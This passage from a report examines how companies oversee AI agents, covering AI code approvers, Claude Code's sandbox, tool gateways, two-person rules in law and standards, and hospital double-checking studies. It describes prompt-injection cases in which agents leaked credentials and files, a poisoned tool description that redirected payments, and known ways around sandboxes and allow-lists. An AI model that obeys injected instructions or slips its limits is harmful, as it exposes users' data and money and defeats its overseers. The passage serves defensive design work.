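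GitHub warns that the setting may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A company could avoid much of this risk by running ordinary tests automatically in workflows that have no access to passwords, and requiring a person to approve workflows that publish software or use sensitive credentials.

### Software as the second reviewer

Since September 2026, the approver in step 6 can also be software. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's automatic reviewer can submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is off by default. If someone pushes new commits (saved changes) after the approval, GitHub dismisses it, so approval of a harmless version doesn't carry over to a later one.

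A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot. If a company counts the automatic reviewer's approval on those too, Mina could ask one GitHub product for a change, have another approve it, and merge it herself. The change would have as many approvals as if Tom had approved it, but only one person would have been involved. A company that needs two people therefore has to explicitly require a human approver.

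Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched in November 2026, can also remove the last person from code review. One agent fixes problems in a pull request and another approves it under a policy the team writes in plain language (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes*, 2026). If GitHub's automatic merging is on, the change can then reach the main version without human involvement. The policy can send certain changes to a human, and Anthropic suggests starting in an observe-only mode.

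Ship keeps the policy in a file in the repository, so a coding agent might propose a change to the rules for approving its own work. The policy should require a person to review any edit to that file. The separate agents may also make the same mistakes as each other, as the models in Kohli's tests often did.

### More code than people can read

Companies are handing approvals to software partly because agents produce changes faster than people can review them. Jacobs reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic says the number of pull requests its Claude Code team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, and that approval had become the bottleneck.

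Anthropic also says the share of changes the team later reversed fell by over 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and they don't imply fewer bad changes in total. If merged changes doubled and the reversed share fell by 40%, reversals would have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed another way.

A SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, published in January 2026 and reported by TechTarget, found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool, so it benefits from such a finding. Developers may skip the check because they expect a colleague to review the pull request later. If the colleague assumes that the author has already checked the code, both may fail to read it properly.

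The effect of overload is easy to miss in an approval log. Suppose a reviewer can read ten changes a day carefully and catches 60% of the faults in them. If he receives 20 and approves ten unread, he catches only 30% of all the faults, but the log still shows a second person's approval for every change.

Automatic reviewers can read everything, but they also miss a good deal. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's results for three levels of review, all of which combine several AI reviewers:

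| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, with a vote on the findings | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks the findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight from three models, plus one that checks the findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and still misses a third of the issues. The catch rates may not be fully comparable, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including customers' work, and Max on 30,000 internal pull requests from GitHub and Microsoft. GitHub also produced all the estimates itself.

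Using different models helped a little. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3%. The pair therefore missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs. This gain was larger than the almost negligible one in Kohli's panel, perhaps because only one reviewer has to notice a bug, whereas Kohli's models had to outvote each other.

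Lite gives up some of that advantage by publishing a finding only when enough of its reviewers report it, so it can discard a real bug that only one of them found. The vote reduces false alarms, which matters when developers are short of time. But when a change could expose customers' data, it would be safer to let any reviewer's objection hold the change until someone investigates the objection.

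### Checking results instead of reading code

Sometimes a company can get independent evidence without a second reviewer. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Agents wrote all the code, and Goldberg's team at Amazon did not review any of it.

In his first experiment, Goldberg had Kiro write tests and correct them until they passed against the real AWS. Kiro then wrote an imitation that had to pass the same tests. An agent that misunderstood a service would usually fail, because the tests already matched the real service's behaviour. Turning the weekend experiment into a product required a lot more engineering on the guardrails. Goldberg was also describing his own team's project on his employer's website. But the method checks the agent's work against evidence from outside the agent, which a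 second model reading the same code would not have.

Few projects have a working original to copy. In Mina's case, tests can show that £5,000.99 now fails, but not whether the company wants the cap to include tax. Tests also cover only what someone thought to test. Relying on them is relatively safe for the emulator, because it runs on a developer's machine and its failures don't take down the real AWS.

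A colleague could have questioned Kiro's request to delete a live environment without reading thousands of lines of code. Such requests should also be rare, so requiring a second person to approve them would add little work. Requiring one for every small code change encourages people to approve changes without reading them, as in Tom's example. Human review is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, changes to the approval rules, and questions about what the company wants. For routine code, good tests and automatic review are probably a better use of the same money, provided the company can quickly reverse a bad change.

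## Limits set by the host, sandboxes and tool gateways

Limits set by the host, such as those of Telescript's places or GitHub's firewall for Copilot, are most useful when a credential turns out to grant too much access, as the engineer's role did in the Kiro outage.

The limits a host can enforce depend on where it checks the agent's actions. An operating system can control which files a program opens and which network addresses it contacts. A tool gateway can read the details of a call, such as the amount of a payment.

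### The sandbox around Claude Code's commands

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025. It applies to shell commands (typed instructions that start other programs) and to every program they start. The operating system enforces the limits while a command runs, so they still hold if the command does more than its name suggests.

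The current documentation from Anthropic gives these defaults:

| Access | Default for sandboxed commands | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Forbid particular paths |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | Block particular paths, or everything outside the working folders |
| Network | No site until someone approves it | Refuse unlisted sites without asking |

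A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that compares the name of the requested site with a list of allowed sites.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Suppose Mina asks Claude Code to run her tests, and a package she downloaded contains a malicious script. Without network limits, the script could read her SSH key, which logs her in to other computers, and send it to an attacker. Without file limits, it could add a line to a file that her computer runs whenever she opens a terminal. That line would later run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

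The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings, even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It gives no method or sample size, and some reduction is expected because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. The figure shows how much less often developers are interrupted, but not how many harmful commands the sandbox blocks. Users approve nearly all prompts anyway, so replacing most of them with a fixed limit is probably still an improvement.

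Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives better evidence that such limits are needed. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer checking whether the action matched the user's instructions would have had little reason to object, because the request came from the user. A network limit could still have blocked the transfer.

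The sandbox's default settings might not have prevented this. A sandboxed command can read the credentials file. In the ordinary mode, Claude Code would have asked the employee before contacting the new address, but the employee had just requested the task and might well have agreed. The sandbox would protect better if it blocked access to credential files and refused unlisted addresses without asking the employee.

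The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, so a sandbox rule can hide a file from shell commands, but hiding it from Claude's Read tool requires a separate permission rule.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally gets a prompt first, but if a standing rule allows commands starting with `curl`, a program for transferring data over the network, Claude can retry those commands without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off.

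### What an allowed address permits

A list of allowed sites doesn't control what an agent does at each site. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so that service was on its list of allowed sites.

In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the service's address was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token.

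Allowing an address in effect permits the use of everything the site offers. Anthropic warns that allowing github.com, for example, can let an attacker take data out. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so malicious code may be able to give an allowed name and reach a different site.

Claude Code can keep credentials away from the sandboxed commands that use them. A command receives a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real credential on requests to approved sites, so someone who copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy read encrypted requests. The user also has to name the approved sites for each credential, or the proxy will insert it in requests to every site the sandbox allows.

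### Confining the programs that offer tools

Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent. Many of them run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, borrow a solution from Android phones, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Their system works like this:

1. The server's developer supplies a manifest, which lists general capabilities such as reading files or contacting the network.
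2. The user turns these into specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that exposes only the permitted files, addresses and settings.
4. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

For the purchasing agent, AgentBound could allow the server that provides the payment tool to contact only the payment service. If an attacker altered the server to send supplier records elsewhere, the container's firewall would block the connection. In one test, AgentBound blocked a similar attack by a maps server that had switched to an attacker's address.

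Bühler and colleagues also built a server that tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded when it ran without restrictions. When they blocked only its network access, it read the key but couldn't send it. When they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key.

AgentBound could not stop an attack that used a server for telling the time. The server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which the agent made through a different tool. That tool still contacted its usual service, so the transfer broke no file or network rule. A gateway with a list of allowed recipients could have refused it.

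AgentBound installs the server's software before it closes the network, so malicious code that runs during installation may be able to send data out. The containers add little delay. In the published measurements, they added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to startup and less than one millisecond on average to common operations such as reading a file.

### Permissions derived from source code

Few developers have written manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 popular MCP servers. One model wrote five drafts for each server from its code and documentation, and another combined them. The researchers report 80.9% accuracy, but this figure is based on very few answers.

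They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Developers' response | Manifests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted as correct | 17 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |

The 80.9% comes from 17 acceptances out of 21 final verdicts. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical. They may not have been, because replying takes less work for a developer who finds nothing wrong than for one who has to explain a mistake.

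Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions agreed with these on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%) about whether a server needed a particular capability. Many of these decisions were easy, because most servers plainly don't need a camera or Bluetooth. A complete match with the handwritten manifest is a stricter test, and 28 of the 48 automatic versions (58%) passed it.

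Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the automatic manifest had left out. A missing capability can stop a server from working, but it doesn't help an attacker. The other six were unnecessary permissions, which are worse for security. None of the developers who replied had pointed out a missing capability, so they may not have checked very thoroughly.

The automatic manifests are therefore useful first drafts, but a person should still review them. One developer objected that a manifest let the server read all the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, when it needed only specific ones. AgentBound addresses this in step 2, where the user chooses the variables, but this protects users only if they know which variables the server needs.

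### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gateway that checks the content of a call. The Open Agent Passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the software running the agent pauses and sends the call to the gateway. Suppose the purchasing agent tries to pay $6,200 and its passport allows $5,000 per transaction. The gateway checks:

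1. whether the passport is active;
2. whether it lists payments as a capability;
3. whether a policy exists for payments;
4. whether the passport has the level of identity verification that the policy requires;
5. whether the details, such as the amount, currency and recipient, satisfy every rule;
6. whether the passport requires human approval.

This payment fails at step 5, and the gateway signs a record of the refusal. If the gateway is unavailable, the agent can't make the payment either, unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The March 2026 specification included step 6, but the working software did not yet implement it.

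All the checks are simple comparisons, so the same call and passport always produce the same result. But the first version checks each call separately, and Uchibeke acknowledges that an agent could get past a limit by splitting a payment, even though his sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

The gateway's median processing time was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests. This excludes network travel time, so an agent would wait longer. Running the check on the local computer avoided the network but took 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate program. Either delay is probably acceptable before a payment, but it could add up for an agent that makes thousands of quick calls.

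### No successes in 879 attempts

Uchibeke tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The contest had five levels, and he compares the first with the last:

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Calls that reached the gateway | 586 | 1,911 |
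| Share of those calls refused | About 1% | 100% |

Participants chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence. Uchibeke describes the groups as comparable but acknowledges that he did not assign people at random. The restrictive level attracted some attackers who were more persistent, which would normally make its result of zero more impressive.

The policy is a bigger problem. Uchibeke describes the restrictive passport as having no capabilities and a limit of $0. A gateway using that passport refuses every transfer, so even perfectly matched groups would have produced the same zero. Elsewhere he writes that the policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within a spending limit, but the gateway would still refuse any other transfer by design.

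No participant found a way round the gateway, including those who sent malformed requests. But most participants were trying to persuade the model, not break into the software. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the result holds only if nobody has compromised the enforcement framework. An attacker who controlled the software running the agent could skip the check.

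The 74.6% is more informative about the model, because the gateway allowed 581 of 586 calls under the permissive policy, leaving the model as almost the only defence. People talked it into a transfer about three times out of four, which is good evidence that a bank shouldn't rely on that model's judgement alone.

A company also needs to know how many legitimate payments a gateway would block, and Uchibeke reports no test of that. A better experiment would assign attackers at random, use a policy that allows ordinary payments, and count the attackers' payments that succeed and the legitimate ones that fail. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gateway and ran the contest, so an independent repeat would be especially useful.

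### One action that each layer would miss

Sandboxes and gateways have different blind spots:

| Action | Sandbox | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent charges $500 through an allowed payment service, although its limit is $100 | **Misses it**: the address is allowed | Refuses it: the amount is too high |
| The agent runs an approved test command, which starts a script that sends an SSH key to an unknown site | Blocks the connection | **Misses it**: the call only asks to run the tests |

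The first case is Uchibeke's example. A sandbox has no record of how much the user wants to pay, and the encrypted request to the payment service looks the same from outside whether the charge is $50 or $500. In the second case, the gateway finishes its check before the script starts. Zhou and Zhang similarly note that confining a program covers activity that tool-call checks may miss.

A company whose agent both runs code and spends money therefore needs both kinds of limit. Even together, they can miss some harm. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that permission for a single call doesn't reveal whether an ordinary argument contains sensitive information. For example, an agent allowed to message a partner firm could send it a confidential price list, because both the recipient and the address would be allowed. Stopping that message requires limits attached to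 the data, such as the labels CaMeL uses.

### Testing the limits

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. A "configuration error" had left the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Operators therefore have to verify a host limit before they rely on it.

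By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the computer lacks a program that the sandbox needs. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run some test commands, one of which tries to create a file in the user's home folder. That attempt should fail in most set-ups.

The agent has to run the test itself, because commands that the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox and can succeed even when the agent's would fail. A full test should also cover the agent's other tools, since blocking a shell command doesn't block the Read tool. The test is worth repeating after updates, because Anthropic has changed several of these rules between versions.

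Good documentation helps people decide what to test. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes but complained that makers of such products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### When user, employer and platform disagree

A user, an employer and the company that provides the agent can all set limits, and these may conflict. Telescript combined its three permits by applying the strictest entry. Claude Code instead combines the lists of allowed sites from different settings files, unless the employer locks the list. In simplified form, the rules are:

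```
Telescript:               allowed = native ∩ regional ∩ local

Claude Code, unlocked:    allowed = (employer ∪ user ∪ project) − denied

Claude Code, locked:      allowed = employer − denied
```

Suppose Mina's employer allows only a package-download site, and Mina adds a file-sharing site to her own settings. Claude Code can use both sites unless the employer locks the list, in which case it can use only the package site. For on/off settings, such as whether the sandbox must run, the employer's value always takes priority. An administrator who assumes that lists work the same way may mistakenly leave them open to users' additions.

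The project's settings come from yet another party, because whoever wrote the code can include a settings file with it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In one, opening Claude Code in a downloaded project was enough to run the code. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings. Until a later update, a project's settings could also re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user had turned off in their own settings.

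A project should be able to tighten limits but not loosen them, since its author may be the attacker. AgentBound has a related problem, because the developer of a server normally writes its manifest. A malicious developer can request broad permissions and hope that the user agrees. An employer could prevent this by setting a maximum set of permissions that no manifest or user may exceed.

Employers and platforms can also disagree about what they need to monitor. Cowork's virtual machine isolates Claude from the rest of the computer, but it also prevents the employer's security software from monitoring what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but an employer that must detect attacks as they happen may reasonably decide not to use the product, even though the isolation protects its files.

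*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes treating conflicting rules as ambiguous and refusing the action. The proposal is untested, but it is a sensible default when one party permits an action and another forbids it. It works less well when one party requires an action. If the employer requires the agent to send activity logs to a monitoring service and the user forbids all network access, refusing the connection leaves the employer without its logs, so someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

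On a company computer, the employer should normally set the outer limit, because it bears most of the loss if the agent leaks data or damages a system. The user should be able to tighten that limit for a particular task. On a personal computer, the user has the best claim to set the outer limit, though the platform can help by choosing safe defaults, especially for people who can't judge a technical request. Anthropic argues that administrators should set fixed boundaries for such users instead of asking them to approve exceptions.

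Some exceptions are unavoidable, and they should be as narrow as possible. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can list the extra sites that one command needs, and a separate model reviews the list together with the command. If the model approves, those sites are open only while that command runs. If the employer has locked the list of allowed sites, Claude Code refuses the exception, and the developer has to ask the employer to change that list.

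Even a locked list doesn't stop a developer from running the command in an ordinary terminal. An agent whose command is refused could suggest this, and a developer in a hurry might paste the command without reading it. The employer therefore also has to limit what the developer's own account can do.

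## Two-person checks in law, security standards and hospitals

Organisations required two people to agree on risky actions long before software agents existed. An American security standard describes such a rule for sensitive computer commands, and EU law will soon require two people to confirm some matches made by biometric systems. For decades, hospitals have had two nurses check medicines, and researchers have tried to measure how much the second check helps.

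### Two people to confirm a face match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can oversee "high-risk" systems. Its fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

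Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to look for banned fans, and the system matches a visitor to one of them. Two trained employees would have to check the match before a steward could turn the visitor away. The rule wouldn't cover a staff entrance that compares an employee's face with the photo on her own pass, because the Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*).

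Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would harm the person most. The Act's introduction, also in DATUREX's copy, says that no decision with an adverse legal effect should rest solely on the output of a system the police use for real-time identification, which calls for some further basis for the decision but not for a second person.

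The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not change the wording of Article 14. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same date. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can generally keep selling the model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

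Article 14(5) is not a general rule for agents, so it would not apply to the purchasing agent's payments or to Kiro's deletion of a live environment. It could affect an agent that acts on a match, for example by cancelling the banned man's season ticket, because the agent would have to wait for the two employees to confirm the man's identity. The employees would not be approving the cancellation itself, so if the agent then cancelled somebody else's ticket, both could still have done their job properly.

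### Dual authorisation in NIST SP 800-53

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures. Its entry AC-3(2) covers what NIST calls dual authorisation, or two-person control. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, the organisation chooses which privileged commands and other actions need this protection, and two authorised individuals must approve each one before it runs. The aim is to reduce the risk from insiders. For example, an administrator who wanted to erase evidence of his own misconduct would need a colleague's help.

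This wording doesn't distinguish commands typed by a person from those issued by an agent. A company could therefore put "delete a live environment" on its list and enforce the control on a coding agent. "Individuals" most naturally means people, so the agent could not be one of the two approvers. The person who started the agent could be one, because the text, unlike GitHub's rule for Copilot, doesn't exclude the requester. In the Kiro outage, approval from the engineer and one colleague would have satisfied the control.

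NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. If Asha and Carla approve every payment together, they can commit fraud every month without anyone else's help. With a rota, they would have to wait until they were on duty together or recruit somebody else. Everyone on the rota must be qualified to judge what they approve. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, another entry in the catalogue, applies dual authorisation to changes in chosen parts of a system, and both people need the expertise to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

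Under AC-3(2), organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. This caveat doesn't automatically exempt emergencies, so an organisation has to decide in advance what one person may do alone. A chemical plant might let a lone night operator close a leaking valve. The caveat would be hard to apply to an outage that costs a company only money.

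### Independent and informed checks

A second person can check a decision in two ways. In an independent check, the second person works out the answer without knowing the first person's. In an informed check, which hospital researchers call "primed", the second person knows the first answer and judges whether it is right.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The correct dose is 180 milligrams. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and calculates 315 milligrams:

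```
correct dose:         15 × 12 = 180 mg
first nurse's dose:   15 × 21 = 315 mg
```

If she tells her colleague "21 kilos, so 315 milligrams", he can repeat the multiplication, find it correct and agree to an overdose. If he reads the chart himself and calculates the dose before hearing hers, their answers differ and they discover the mistake. Neither method helps if somebody wrote the wrong weight on the chart, since both nurses rely on it.

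The rules differ in how far they require independence. A children's hospital in Sydney, where researchers later observed the nurses at work, had the strictest:

| Rule | What the two people judge | Do they have to judge separately? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Whether the system has identified the right person | Yes |
| NIST AC-3(2) | Whether a listed command or action may go ahead | The text doesn't require it |
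| NIST CM-5(4) | Whether a change correctly implements an approved one | The text doesn't require it |
| Sydney hospital's policy | The order, the patient, the dose and its preparation | Yes, and neither nurse may tell the other the details |

Of the three official rules, only the European one requires separate judgement, and even that rule doesn't forbid the second employee from seeing what the first decided. Both employees also start from the system's answer. After reading that the system recognised a banned fan, they may look for similarities and overlook differences. The stadium could reduce this risk by showing each employee the visitor's picture beside several faces from the list, without marking the system's choice.

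NIST's omission makes more sense given its stated aim. The second person's separate account and freedom to refuse matter most when the threat is a dishonest administrator. A second person who just accepts the first one's answer adds very little protection against an honest mistake.

### Thirteen studies of double-checking

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of the evidence on whether a second check reduces errors when hospital staff give medicines. The reviewers found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from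 informed ones.

Many of the results below are odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of an error with a second check by the odds without one, so a value below 1 means errors were less likely with the second check. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the result is consistent with no effect.

| Study in the review | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on three wards for older patients, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses, 2.98 with one | Found some errors only through voluntary reports |
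| Trial with insulin, 5,238 injections | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors in one group, and researchers searched the records in the other |
| Observation in a Finnish hospital, 1,058 doses | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72) | Did not assign doses to one or two nurses at random |
| Simulation with 43 pairs of nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose with a required double check, 9% without | Small, and the two groups gave different drugs |

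The simulation is the good-quality study that found no significant link, but it is weak evidence that a second check is useless. Seven of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose when the rules required a double check, compared with two of 22 when they didn't. With so few pairs, even a large difference can be due to chance. Pairs that checked independently also caught the planted errors more often than pairs that used an informed check. But a second nurse sometimes reassured a colleague who was rightly suspicious, so a second person can also make things worse.

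Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. The two positions are close, because poor studies can't show whether a second check works. Until there are better studies, what a hospital should do depends on how burdensome the check is.

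### 5,140 doses in a children's hospital

The Sydney study was much larger than the good-quality studies in the review. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The researchers' definition of an error included departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy, so the error rates are high and most of the errors may not have been dangerous.

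Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines and gave nurses a flow chart showing how to do one. For some lower-risk medicines, such as creams and vitamins, the check was optional.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Doses with an independent double check | 36 | 7 |
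| Errors per 100 doses, with and without a double check | 72 and 71 | 29 and 37 |
| Odds ratio for any error | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Odds ratio for more serious potential harm | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

The odds ratios allow for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, so they don't exactly match the raw error rates.

Where the policy required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but only 1% of the doses got the independent check that the policy described. The informed checks that nurses did instead had no measurable benefit. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is less precise than the total number of doses suggests and doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. There were only 43 independent checks, too few to test whether independence would have helped.

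The optional checks complicate the argument for independence. Nearly all of them were informed too, yet nurses who chose to have one made fewer errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they had a specific doubt. A colleague asked about such a doubt may pay more attention than one who has to sign for every dose. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and a less busy nurse may make fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for such factors, but only a randomised trial could settle whether the optional checks themselves reduced errors.

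*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows how a check can fail under pressure. In these exercises, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognise the mistake.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that nurses often skipped or weakened double-checks because of workplace problems, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some nurses thought the risk too low to justify a check. Training with feedback, reminders and barcode systems that audit the checks improved compliance in some studies, although few hospitals had evaluated them well. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show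 that the second nurse checked independently.

### From medicines to an agent's actions

The effect sizes from hospitals don't apply to agents. Observers in Sydney recorded about 70 errors for every 100 doses that required a check, but most of an agent's requests may be harmless. Approvers who rarely see a bad request tend to stop reading them. Nurses can also compare a physical drug with a chart, while someone approving an agent's action often has only a screen. The studies covered honest mistakes, so they provide no evidence on how often a second person notices a forged document or stops a thief, the main purpose of AC-3(2).

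They are better evidence of how people carry out a two-person rule. The Sydney nurses had a clear policy and good reason to care, and they still told each other the answers. A company that only writes "two independent approvals" into its policy should expect much the same. Two approvals in an agent's log could come from people who looked at the same request, with the second already knowing that the first had agreed. Quorum calculations that assume independent errors would then overstate the rule's safety.

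Software can enforce independent checks more easily than a busy ward can. A tool gateway could hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided, and it could withhold part of the agent's proposal from one of them. For a payment to a new supplier, Asha could see the proposed payment, while Carla would see only the supplier's name and the invoice number. Carla would look up the account in the company's supplier records, take the amount from the invoice, and type both in. If her entries differed from the agent's call, the gateway would hold the payment. Even an overworked approver who might otherwise click "approve" without reading would have to look up the account number to enter it correctly.

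An independent check works only when the second person can find the answer separately. Before an agent deletes a live environment, for example, a colleague can check the traffic to see whether anyone is using it before reading the agent's reasons. A reviewer judging the tone of a draft email has no separate source to consult and has to read the draft, so only an informed check is possible. That check may still be useful if the agent's user asks about a specific concern.

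Independent checks take time. In Sydney, even the mostly informed checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours of work a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. If checking a payment took as long, a company whose agent made 200 payments a day would need about 21 hours of a second person's time every day. If ten of those payments went to new suppliers, checking only those ten would take a little over an hour.
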